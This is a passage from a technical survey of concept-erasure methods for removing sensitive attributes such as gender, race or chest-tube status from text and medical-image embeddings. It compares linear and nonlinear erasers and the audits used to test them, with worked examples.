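Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The custodian trains a linear classifier to predict $S$. The classifier's score depends only on the part of the embedding that lies along its weight vector $w$, so the custodian subtracts that part:

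$$E' = E - \frac{w\cdot E}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The classifier now gives everyone the same score. A new classifier trained on $E'$ may still succeed by using another direction, so the custodian deletes that one too and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common group. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a set of embeddings for single words, to hide whether a word is associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two kinds of word apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

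INLP can delete far more than necessary. In the two-number example, a linear classifier trained to minimise squared error has weights in the proportion (2, −1). The negative weight on $x_2$ cancels some of the variation in $x_1$ that is unrelated to the groups. Deleting that direction leaves only the line through the origin and (1, 2), on which the group means are (−0.2, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.4). Because the means still differ, INLP runs a second round, which deletes the rest of the embedding.

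### A single projection

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, a method that searches directly for the best deletion. Its training is adversarial, as in adversarial debiasing, but the component that hides the attribute can only choose which $k$ directions to delete.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* solves this contest exactly for linear regression. The direction to delete is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, which in the example is $x_1$ alone. Logistic regression has no such formula, and the search is difficult because a mixture of two deletions is usually not a deletion. The paper's method, R-LACE, therefore also allows mixtures, which shrink some directions partially. The set of options is then convex, so training can search it in small steps, alternating between the two sides of the contest.

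On the GloVe embeddings, deleting one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached that point after deleting 20. In the same year, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested an even simpler method, which computes the mean embedding of each group and deletes the direction from one mean to the other. This single step hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

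### Why equal means are what matters

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why such a simple step works. They call an embedding linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of $S$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. Squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression are both convex. They showed that an embedding is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean embedding.

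First, suppose the means are equal. Take any linear score $w\cdot E+b$ and look at one group $g$, whose mean embedding is $m_g$. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number, the group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(w\cdot E+b,\,g)\mid S=g\big]\;\ge\;\ell(w\cdot m_g+b,\,g)$$

For instance, if two patients with the attribute get scores of −1 and 3, their log losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. If both got the average score of 1, the average log loss would be 0.31. Since all the groups have the same mean $m$, they also have the same average score, $w\cdot m+b$. A predictor that ignores the embedding and gives everyone that score therefore does at least as well as the original, for any $w$.

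Now suppose instead that the embedding is linearly guarded, so a constant guess is optimal for log loss. Let $q$ be the share of patients with the attribute. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability $q$ and has $w=0$. For log loss, the derivative with respect to a patient's score is the predicted probability minus the true label, so the derivative with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb E[(q-S)E]=q(1-q)(m_0-m_1)$$

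where $m_1$ is the mean embedding of patients with the attribute and $m_0$ that of the others. At an optimum the derivative has to be zero, and since both groups exist, this is only possible if $m_0=m_1$. If the means differed, a small step of $w$ towards $m_1-m_0$ would lower the loss. In the example, the derivative is (−0.5, 0), so a predictor improves by giving $x_1$ a small positive weight. The argument for more than two groups is the same.

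Apart from its sign, the right-hand side is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute. A custodian can therefore check linear guardedness on a given dataset by computing averages, without training probes.

The guarantee covers convex losses but not the error rate of yes-or-no decisions, which is not convex. The embedding in the earlier example, with equal means but different spreads, is linearly guarded, yet the cutoff at 1.57 was right 62% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guarding by accuracy in the INLP paper, and the same embedding is not guarded under that definition.

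### The smallest change that equalises the means

Suppose the custodian replaces each embedding with $AE+b$, where $A$ is a matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. The groups' new means are equal exactly when $A(m_1-m_0)=0$. Many matrices do this, including the one that turns every embedding into zeros. LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance:

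$$r(E)=E-W^{+}PW(E-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. $W$ whitens the embeddings, rescaling and mixing their coordinates until every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. $P$ picks out the part of the whitened embedding that lies along its covariance with the attribute $S$, which is the one direction correlated with $S$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. LEACE removes this part from the embedding.

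For a patient at (2, 1) in the example, the steps are:

1. Whitening moves the patient to about (1.32, 0.74).
2. The difference between the group means now points along (0.98, −0.21). Removing the patient's component in that direction leaves (0.21, 0.98).
3. Unwhitening gives (0.5, 1).

In general, LEACE sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0.5x_2,\ x_2)$, and both group means go to (0, 0). It is easy to see why this is the best choice. The output may not use $x_1$, because that is where the means differ. It can keep $x_2$ as it is, and the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is the covariance divided by the variance of $x_2$, which is 0.5. The mean squared change is

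$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1-0.5x_2)=2-2(0.5)(0.5)+0.25=1.75$$

Deleting $x_1$ would also equalise the means, but with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE makes a smaller change because it replaces $x_1$ with an estimate based on the rest of the embedding.

The custodian needs labels for $S$ only to fit the eraser, and can then apply it to new patients whose attribute is unrecorded. If every patient has a label, the custodian can make an even smaller change by subtracting the difference between each group's mean and the overall mean. In the example, the size of the change is then 1 instead of 1.75.

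LEACE also deletes few directions, at most one fewer than the number of groups. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from embeddings produced by BERT, a widely used language model, LEACE deleted 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always choosing the most common one.

### Gender in online biographies

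The usual test dataset for these methods is a set of short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019, labelled with each person's gender and one of 28 professions. Ravfogel and colleagues used the 393,423 that were still online, with 255,710 for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing. The task is to predict the profession from BERT's embedding of the biography while hiding the gender. Hiding gender is hard to do without losing some accuracy on profession, because many professions have far more of one gender than the other.

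The table gives results Ravfogel and colleagues reported for R-LACE and INLP on frozen BERT embeddings. In each case, they trained new linear classifiers after erasure.

| Erasure | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |
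| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.5% | 30.0% |

They also trained two versions of BERT with a gradient-reversal layer. The adversaries performed close to chance, but new classifiers still identified gender more than 99% of the time, a larger gap than Elazar and Goldberg had found.

Belrose and colleagues then ran LEACE on the same kind of embeddings. Of the three methods, only LEACE reduced logistic regression to exactly chance accuracy with a small change to the embeddings, although R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. Accuracy for profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and recovered to 78.1% when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings. R-LACE had lost only 0.3 points in its own experiment. The two experiments prepared the embeddings differently, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign that LEACE's smaller change made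 the embeddings more useful for this task.

They also measured whether the profession classifier treated men and women differently. For each profession, they compared the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. Erasure reduced the root mean square difference over all professions from 0.198 to 0.084. It also reduced the correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession from 0.867 to 0.392. But refitting the classifier raised the root mean square difference to 0.158. Recipients of shared embeddings train their own classifiers, so the refitted figure is the relevant one for them, and by that measure most of the improvement disappeared.

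### Preserving what the task needs

If the task and the attribute are correlated, deleting the attribute's direction can also remove some of the task's signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this with SPLINCE. Like LEACE, SPLINCE reduces the covariance between the embedding and $S$ to zero, but it also leaves the embedding's covariance with the task label $Y$ unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, it chooses the one that changes the embeddings least.

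Suppose that in the example both $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a covariance of 0.2 with the diagnosis. LEACE reduces the first covariance to 0.1, because its first output is $0.5x_2$, and leaves the second at 0.2. To keep the first at 0.2 without using $x_1$, SPLINCE has to replace $x_1$ with $x_2$, sending $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$. Its mean squared change is therefore larger, 2 instead of 1.75. If the diagnosis had been correlated with $x_1$ alone, there would have been no solution, because SPLINCE would have had to preserve the same direction it had to delete.

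This looks like a clear gain for the recipient, yet a recipient who trains a new linear classifier without regularisation gets the same predictions from either method. In the example, a classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives these scores:

$$\text{LEACE: } (0.5w_1+w_2)\,x_2 \qquad\qquad \text{SPLINCE: } (w_1+w_2)\,x_2$$

Either formula can produce any multiple of $x_2$ and nothing else. Training searches the same set of scores in both cases, so it finds the same best one. Holstege and colleagues proved this in general for projections that map the same directions to zero. If $A$ and $B$ are two such projections, $B$ maps $E-BE$ to zero, so $A$ does too, and $AE=ABE$. Any linear score of $AE$ is therefore also a linear score of $BE$, and vice versa. By the same argument, deleting the difference between the group means would give this recipient the same predictions as LEACE.

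The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE does matter when the recipient trains a classifier with a penalty on large weights, as the machine-learning library scikit-learn does by default in logistic regression. A score of exactly $x_2$ requires a sum of squared weights of at least 0.8 with LEACE and 0.5 with SPLINCE, so the penalty shrinks the task signal less with SPLINCE. The choice also matters when nobody retrains the classifier, because an existing linear score keeps its covariance with the diagnosis under SPLINCE but not necessarily under LEACE.

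Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of language models, leaving the layers themselves unchanged. For one version of Meta's LLaMA, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between the embedding's coordinates. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect.

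*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures how much erasing one concept with LEACE makes another harder to predict, then trains a transformation that separates the two before erasure. Across several datasets and existing erasers, the transformation raised accuracy in the worst-served group by an average of 21.9 points, while leakage stayed about the same.

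### Patients who were not in the fitting data

The proof applies to the means of the data the custodian used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on the same data will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is no evidence about other patients. An auditor needs patients whose data were not used to fit the eraser.

For new patients, the error comes from the group means, which the custodian can only estimate. Suppose the eraser's data has $n$ patients, half of them in each group, and the embedding has $d$ numbers. Suppose also that both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. In units where every direction has a variance of 1 within each group, the estimated difference between the means has a squared error of about $4/n$ in each direction. The eraser deletes the estimated difference, so when the original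 difference was large, nearly all of this error remains as a real difference between the groups:

$$\Delta^2\approx\frac{4d}{n}$$

$\Delta$ is the distance between the group means, in standard deviations, along the direction that separates them best. With BERT's 768-number embeddings and 10,000 patients, $\Delta$ would be about 0.55, and a linear attacker who knew the best direction would have an AUROC of about 0.65. With the 255,710 training biographies, $\Delta$ is about 0.11 and the AUROC would be 0.53, which is easy to overlook in a test of accuracy. A hospital would need labels for about 1.4 million patients to do equally well with the Boston release, which has 4,096 numbers per image.

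These figures are for the strongest linear attacker. A real attacker would have to learn the remaining difference from many labelled patients. But rare attributes make the custodian's position worse. In general, the squared error is $d(1/n_0+1/n_1)$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups, so it depends mostly on the smaller group. If only 500 of the 10,000 patients had a chest tube, the squared error would be about five times as large as with equal groups.

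Errors in the estimated covariance are less serious. They make LEACE change the embeddings more than necessary, but any matrix that maps the true difference between the means to zero protects the attribute equally well. A custodian can also reduce $d$ before fitting the eraser. Ravfogel and colleagues used PCA to reduce the BERT embeddings to 300 dimensions before running R-LACE. That reduction would cut the squared error by about 60%.

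All of this assumes that the new patients come from the same population. At another hospital, with different scanners and a different mix of ages, the two means may be far apart again. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in the INLP paper that this assumption is hard to meet in practice. They also noted that a classifier may still recover gender within a single profession, such as nursing, even when the dataset as a whole is guarded.

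### Classifiers with more than two outputs

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, found that when embeddings are linearly guarded, whether the predictions of a linear classifier trained on them can still reveal the attribute $S$ depends on how many classes the classifier can predict. A log-linear model is logistic regression or its extension to several classes, which turns one linear score per class into probabilities. They call an embedding log-linearly guarded if the information about $S$ that such models can use, measured as Xu and colleagues proposed, is below a small number $\varepsilon$.

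For a classifier with two possible answers, they proved that the answers are safe under certain conditions. In the version based on accuracy, if the groups are equally common and every linear classifier predicts $S$ with less than 52% accuracy, the share of positive decisions made by any linear classifier differs between the groups by less than 4 percentage points. Madras and colleagues had used the same relation between an adversary's score and a decision gap. But this guarantee requires a limit on accuracy, and the example with different spreads showed that LEACE doesn't provide one.

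With more than two possible answers, the protection can fail completely. The construction that shows this uses four clusters of embeddings, one in each quadrant of a plane. The first example of what linear probes miss has the same arrangement, with the attribute present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The embeddings with the attribute and those without it both have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would leave them unchanged.

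Suppose a recipient trains a linear classifier for four diagnoses, and its weights are 3 × (1, 1), 3 × (−1, 1), 3 × (−1, −1) and 3 × (1, −1). A patient at (1, 1) gets scores of 6, 0, −6 and 0, which give the first diagnosis a probability of 99.5%. Every other patient's predicted diagnosis likewise identifies their quadrant. Anyone who sees only the predicted diagnoses can infer the attribute perfectly, since it is present for the first and third diagnoses and absent for the other two. Each of the four scores has the same average in both groups, as the theorem requires. The leak comes from choosing the highest score, which is a nonlinear step.

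Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on the biographies after using R-LACE to hide gender. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier for each of 15 pairs of professions. The predicted professions revealed much less about gender than the original embeddings did. A two-way classifier trained to reveal gender revealed somewhat more, because R-LACE's protection didn't carry over perfectly to new biographies.

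When such a classifier sorted the biographies into four to eight classes instead of two, its outputs were enough to recover gender almost completely. The classes were unrelated to profession, so the experiment doesn't establish how much an ordinary classifier for 28 professions would reveal about gender. A linear classifier with eight outputs, followed by a second classifier that takes those outputs as input, is in effect a neural network with eight hidden units, which any recipient could train in minutes.

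## Erasure methods against nonlinear attackers

An eraser that gives every group the same mean embedding stops linear predictors, but a small neural network can use any other difference between the groups. To stop every possible attacker, the eraser has to give the embeddings the same distribution in each group. If some region of the embedding space held 5% of the first group and 3% of the second, an attacker could beat guessing by predicting the first group for every embedding in that region.

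The earlier example, where a single number $x$ follows $N(0,1)$ in group A and $N(0,9)$ in group B, shows why this is hard. Dividing group B's numbers by 3 would make the distributions identical and lose nothing, but the eraser also has to work on patients whose group nobody recorded, so it can't divide only group B's numbers. It could instead keep only the sign of $x$, which is positive for half of each group and so tells an attacker nothing about the group. But the recipient would then get only one bit per patient, which is useless if the diagnosis depends on the size of $x$.

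### The most an eraser can keep

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, studied how much an embedding can retain once it reveals nothing at all about the attribute. Call the erased embedding $Z$. Their limit is

$$I(Z;E)\le H(E\mid S)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that $Z$ keeps about the original embedding. The right side is how uncertain someone who knows $S$ is about the original embedding. Because the eraser takes only $E$ as input, $I(Z;E)=I(Z;S)+I(Z;E\mid S)$. Perfect erasure makes $I(Z;S)$ zero, and $I(Z;E\mid S)$ can't exceed $H(E\mid S)$. This argument assumes a finite number of possible embeddings, none of which occurs in two groups.

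Suppose there are four equally common embeddings, one each for sick men, healthy men, sick women and healthy women, and the custodian wants to hide sex. The embedding carries 2 bits, so the limit on what an eraser can keep is 1 bit. An eraser that outputs "sick" or "healthy" reaches this limit. Another eraser could give sick men and healthy women one output and everyone else a second output. It would also hide sex perfectly and keep 1 bit, but its output would reveal nothing about who is sick. The limit depends only on how much information is kept, regardless of whether a recipient needs it.

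Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that the limit can be reached only if the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning the same list of probabilities attached to different embeddings. This is true for an eraser that always turns the same embedding into the same output, but not for one that can randomise. Suppose men are split 50/50 between two embeddings and women 90/10. The eraser sends the first male embedding to output 1, and the second to output 2 (80% of the time) or output 3 (20%). It sends the common female embedding to output 1 five times in nine and otherwise to output 2, and the rare one to output 3. Both sexes then get the three outputs with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so the output doesn't reveal sex. Anyone who knows a patient's sex can still work back from the output to the embedding, which is what reaching the limit requires. The limit here is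 about 0.73 bits.

Their own eraser requires the groups' distributions to be known. On synthetic data, it erased the attribute completely, and it reached the theoretical limit on utility when those distributions were permutations of each other. For real text embeddings, including one set with 3,072 dimensions, they had to estimate the distributions from samples, and they suspect this reduced utility somewhat. The theory sets an upper limit on utility but provides no way to check that an eraser fitted to a sample hides the attribute in the whole population.

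### Linear erasure in a kernel space

A more practical idea is to turn the nonlinear problem into a linear one. A kernel measures the similarity between two embeddings as if each had first been expanded into a longer list of features, such as squares and products. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) ran the same contest as R-LACE in such a feature space, then trained an MLP to map the result back to ordinary embeddings. This stopped attackers who used the same kernel, but attackers with other kernels could still recover gender.

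The one-number example shows another gap. Expand $x$ into the two features $(x, x^2)$. The group means are (0, 1) and (0, 9), so linear erasure replaces $x^2$ with a constant, and the means agree. But $x$ remains, so an attacker can square it again and be right 74% of the time, exactly as before. The guarantee covers weighted sums of the remaining features, not new features computed from them. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes the same criticism of this method and of kSAL, a kernel method that removes the directions with the highest covariance with the attribute.

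### HSIC and the two steps of Obliviator

Obliviator, in the version of March 2026, tries to remove any dependence that a smooth function of the erased embedding could exploit. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Imagine searching for a function of the embedding and a function of the attribute, both limited in size, whose values have the largest possible covariance. Then search for the next such pair, at right angles to the first, and so on. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances. Nobody has to carry out the search, because the sum can be estimated directly from $n$ patients:

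$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity of every pair of embeddings, $L$ contains the similarity of every pair of attribute values, $H$ subtracts averages, and $\operatorname{tr}$ sums the diagonal. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and an entry of $L$ is 1 if two patients are in the same group and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then a quarter of the difference between the average embedding similarity within groups and the average across them.

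In the example, using the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ as the similarity gives an average of 0.577 within group A, 0.229 within group B and 0.302 across the groups, so HSIC is ((0.577 + 0.229)/2 − 0.302)/4 ≈ 0.025. With the plain product $xx'$ as the similarity, all three averages are zero and so is HSIC, which is why linear methods find nothing to remove. With Gaussian kernels and others called characteristic, the HSIC of the whole population is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

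Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small network whose output $Z$ should have a low HSIC with the attribute and a high HSIC with what the custodian wants to keep. The network minimises
$$\text{HSIC}(Z,S)-\tau_0\,\text{HSIC}(Z,E)-\tau_i\,\text{HSIC}(Z,E_i)-\tau_y\,\text{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$
where $E$ is the original embedding, $E_i$ is the version that entered this round, and the weights $\tau$ set the priorities. The last term needs task labels, and a custodian who doesn't know the recipients' tasks has to leave it out.
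2. It freezes the network and looks for nonlinear functions of $Z$ that covary strongly with the things to keep and have no covariance with the attribute, as far as the kernel can detect. This problem has an exact solution. The values of the best functions become the embedding for the next round.

HSIC adds many links together into one number, so training can lose a weak but useful link with little penalty. The second step addresses this by making such links more prominent and therefore harder to lose in the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the second step, the attackers' accuracy on gender fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before it reached chance.

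### What each further point of erasure costs

After every round, Akbari and colleagues trained new attackers on the attribute and a new classifier on the task, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. The curve shows how much utility the custodian gives up at each level of protection. They reported the highest accuracy among ten attackers: three MLPs and seven support vector machines (SVMs), which here classify an embedding by its Gaussian similarity to training examples.

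They compared Obliviator with INLP, kSAL, AdS, FaRM and KRaM. AdS fine-tunes the language model against an adversary. FaRM and KRaM train a network to spread out the embeddings within each group. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, explain that this is not enough for KRaM, because two groups could expand side by side and a curved boundary would still separate them. Squeezing all the embeddings together would hide the groups but destroy most other information. KRaM therefore penalises changes in the total volume that the embeddings occupy, so a group can hardly spread out without overlapping the other.

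On frozen BERT embeddings, without task labels, the best of the earlier methods left the attackers 8 percentage points above chance for gender in the biographies. For race in tweets, where the labels reflect dialect, the gap was 9 points in the sentiment data and 12 in the mention data. With fine-tuned BERT and task labels, the gaps were 14, 13 and 12 points, respectively. Obliviator got close to chance in all six cases, though the last few points took the longest. On the frozen biographies, it needed 22 seconds to bring the attackers' accuracy from 99.4% down to 70%, and 324 seconds to bring it from 60% to chance.

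How much usefulness a representation loses when an attribute is erased depends on how closely the attribute is related to the task. Akbari and colleagues tested this on DeepMoji embeddings of tweets by varying the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, with the complementary share among sad tweets. They erased the attribute without using task labels. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment prediction.

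| Attackers' accuracy for race | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment are unrelated, and by almost 15 points at the strongest correlation. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of HSIC, but some loss would be unavoidable even with a perfect estimate. If 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% in the other, a classifier that can't tell the dialects apart must label the same share of tweets happy in each. Whatever that share is, the classifier will be wrong about at least 30% of tweets from that population.

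### Matching distributions with a projection

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) restricts the eraser to an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions of the embedding and leaves the rest unchanged. Its method, LEOPARD, chooses which directions to delete by minimising a distance between the groups' distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy. For an attribute with two values, the square of this distance is proportional to HSIC, so LEOPARD and Obliviator are designed to reduce the same quantity but allow different changes to the embedding. The better version of LEOPARD applies a form of LEACE first, because matching the distributions approximately can leave their means slightly different.

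The custodian decides how many dimensions to keep. The table gives results for BERT embeddings of the biographies, which have 768 dimensions.

| Erasure | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

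On tweets the order was reversed. FaRM and KRaM brought the attackers down to 53.7% for race and kept 73.9% for sentiment, while LEOPARD, with 15 dimensions left, brought them down only to 57.2% and kept 70.2%. A projection can't rearrange the embeddings, so it has to delete every direction that carries traces of the attribute, even if there are many. In the one-number example, the only projection that hides the group deletes $x$ entirely, including its sign. Saillenfest and Lemberger assume that the information about the attribute is confined to a limited set of directions, and they don't prove how much any given projection leaks.

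Their attackers were MLPs from a standard software library, and they averaged the accuracy over five runs. KRaM came within 3 points of chance on the biographies, while Akbari and colleagues found that every earlier method was at least 8 points from chance on the same kind of embeddings. The two groups' versions of KRaM may differ, but part of the gap is probably because Akbari and colleagues took the best of ten varied attackers instead of the average of five similar ones. A real attacker would also use whichever classifier worked best.

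### Reconstruction combined with independence

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) keeps HSIC for hiding the attribute but replaces the terms that preserve everything else. The method trains an encoder that maps each embedding to $Z$, and a decoder that reconstructs the embedding from $Z$ and the true value of $S$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weight times $\text{HSIC}(Z,S)$. Since the decoder already receives $S$, storing it in $Z$ does not reduce the reconstruction error.

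If $Z$ is independent of $S$, then

$$I(Z;E)=H(E\mid S)-H(E\mid Z,S)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains for the decoder. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero, and $Z$ then reaches the limit on what an eraser can keep. Simai and colleagues conclude that perfect reconstruction and independence are together sufficient for what they call perfect nonlinear guardedness, but their theorem assumes independence. It proves that an embedding which already hides the attribute from everyone, and allows perfect reconstruction, keeps as much as possible. It doesn't prove that training will produce such an embedding, as they state explicitly. They also prove that a small reconstruction error limits how much of the other information is lost, but this result has no bearing on secrecy.

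The theorem also assumes that each embedding is determined by $S$ and a second factor that contains everything else and is independent of $S$. This can't be strictly true of the biographies, where profession is correlated with gender. In a simulation that violated this assumption to increasing degrees, attackers still predicted $S$ no better than chance, and the method lost only the part of the second factor that depended on $S$.

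The theorem also counts information as kept if a decoder that knows the sex can recover all of it. The eraser that pairs sick men with healthy women therefore satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, even though a recipient who doesn't know the sex can recover nothing about the diagnosis. Simai and colleagues do assume elsewhere that no two values of the second factor are equally likely, which would rule out this eraser in the ideal case, but they use that assumption only for a different result.

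In practice the method keeps useful information. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, when attackers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, a new classifier got 74% of professions right. With Obliviator, the profession accuracy was about 56% without task labels and 61% with them. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each method, so all the results look somewhat better than a typical run would. Their main attacker was an MLP with five hidden layers, and they also tried a four-layer MLP, SVMs and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the biographies these three scored between 54.3% and 56.8%, where chance is 53.7%. For race in the mention tweets, the four-layer MLP scored 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, where chance is 50.1%, so an audit using only that MLP would have missed more than half of the leak.

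### Chance-level scores and independence

Akbari and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy while developing Obliviator. After they trained a four-layer network in one go, their MLP attackers predicted gender at chance, but an SVM was about 80% accurate. They then reduced the embedding with Obliviator's second step, and new MLPs did about as well as the SVM. The embedding had still contained the information, but in a form the first MLPs had trouble learning. To guard against such failures, they also tested whether a five-layer MLP could memorise the gender labels of its own training data. By the end of the erasure, it hardly could. This is better evidence of erasure than a low test score, though it still depends on the choice of network.

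Simai and colleagues tested for independence without training a classifier. They computed HSIC on tweets that the eraser had not seen, shuffled the race labels 500 times, and checked whether the real value was unusually high compared with the values from shuffled labels. If race and the embedding were independent, about one test in 20 would give a false alarm. With samples of 1,000 tweets, none of 20 tests detected any dependence. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 detected it in the mention data and 10 of 20 in the sentiment data. So the erased embeddings are not independent of race, and the theorem's main condition fails on this data, although the remaining dependence is weak enough that an auditor running this test with only 1,000 labelled tweets would have missed it.

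A larger sample can reveal a weaker dependence, but no sample can show that there is none. Suppose the embeddings of one patient in 10,000 contain an unmistakable trace of the sensitive attribute, and the rest contain none. An audit of 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of including no such patient. Every attacker would then score at chance, and the embeddings would pass every test of independence. In a release the size of the Boston archive, with one image per patient, about 37 people would be exposed. To conclude anything about patients outside the sample, an auditor has to assume something about the distribution or the attackers. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth, because without such a restriction, a complicated enough function can always fit a pattern in a finite sample, even when the embedding and the attribute are independent.

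## A test release of chest radiograph embeddings that passed two audits and still leaked

The erasers described so far are designed to hide an attribute across a whole population. But when a hospital shares embeddings for one particular diagnosis, the diagnosis already reveals something about the attribute. He et al. tested LEACE in this situation, with pneumothorax as the task label $Y$ and a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, as the sensitive attribute $S$.

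Pneumothorax classifiers often rely on chest tubes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found a tube in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in a public test set. A network detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.94 with a tube and 0.77 without one, so it did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with a tube and 0.812 without. They also inspected five images and found that automatic labels had missed a tube in three.

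He and colleagues needed more reliable labels than that, so they used CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand on which experts had outlined each pneumothorax and chest tube. Their main encoder was RAD-DINO, and they repeated the test with BiomedCLIP and DINOv2. According to the encoders' documentation, none of the three was trained on these images.

### What the diagnosis alone gives away

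An attacker who already knows the diagnosis can guess the tube from that alone, which is called imputation, and changing the embeddings can't prevent it. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argued in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that an attack should have to beat imputation before anyone blames the model for a leak. In one of their tests, attackers picked the 100 patients in a set of Texas hospital records who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 other records to learn from, an attacker with no access to the trained model got about 62% of the picks right, and one who could query the model got about 60%. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 33%, and an attacker who could inspect the model's internal workings reached 50%. How much a model helps an attacker therefore depends on how much the attacker already knows.

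Conditional leakage exists if, among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings are distributed differently for those with a tube than for those without one.

The counts in CANDID-PTX show how far imputation can go:

| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

The 170 images in the second row are not necessarily errors, since doctors also use chest tubes to drain fluid or blood. A pneumothorax appears in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (88.1%) and in 1,943 of the 17,814 without one (10.9%). The difference measures the association between the two:

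$$\beta = 0.881 - 0.109 \approx 0.77$$

Now suppose an attacker uses the diagnosis as a score for the tube, 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. Draw one image with a tube and one without. The first has the higher score if it alone shows a pneumothorax, which happens in 0.8805 × 0.8909 ≈ 0.7845 of such pairs. The two images tie in another 0.2025, and ties count half, so the AUROC is

$$0.7845 + \frac{0.2025}{2} \approx 0.886$$

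In general, the value is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{|\beta|}{2}$, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. If there is no conditional leakage, no score computed from the embedding can exceed this ceiling, because the embedding then predicts the tube no better than a noisy copy of the diagnosis would.

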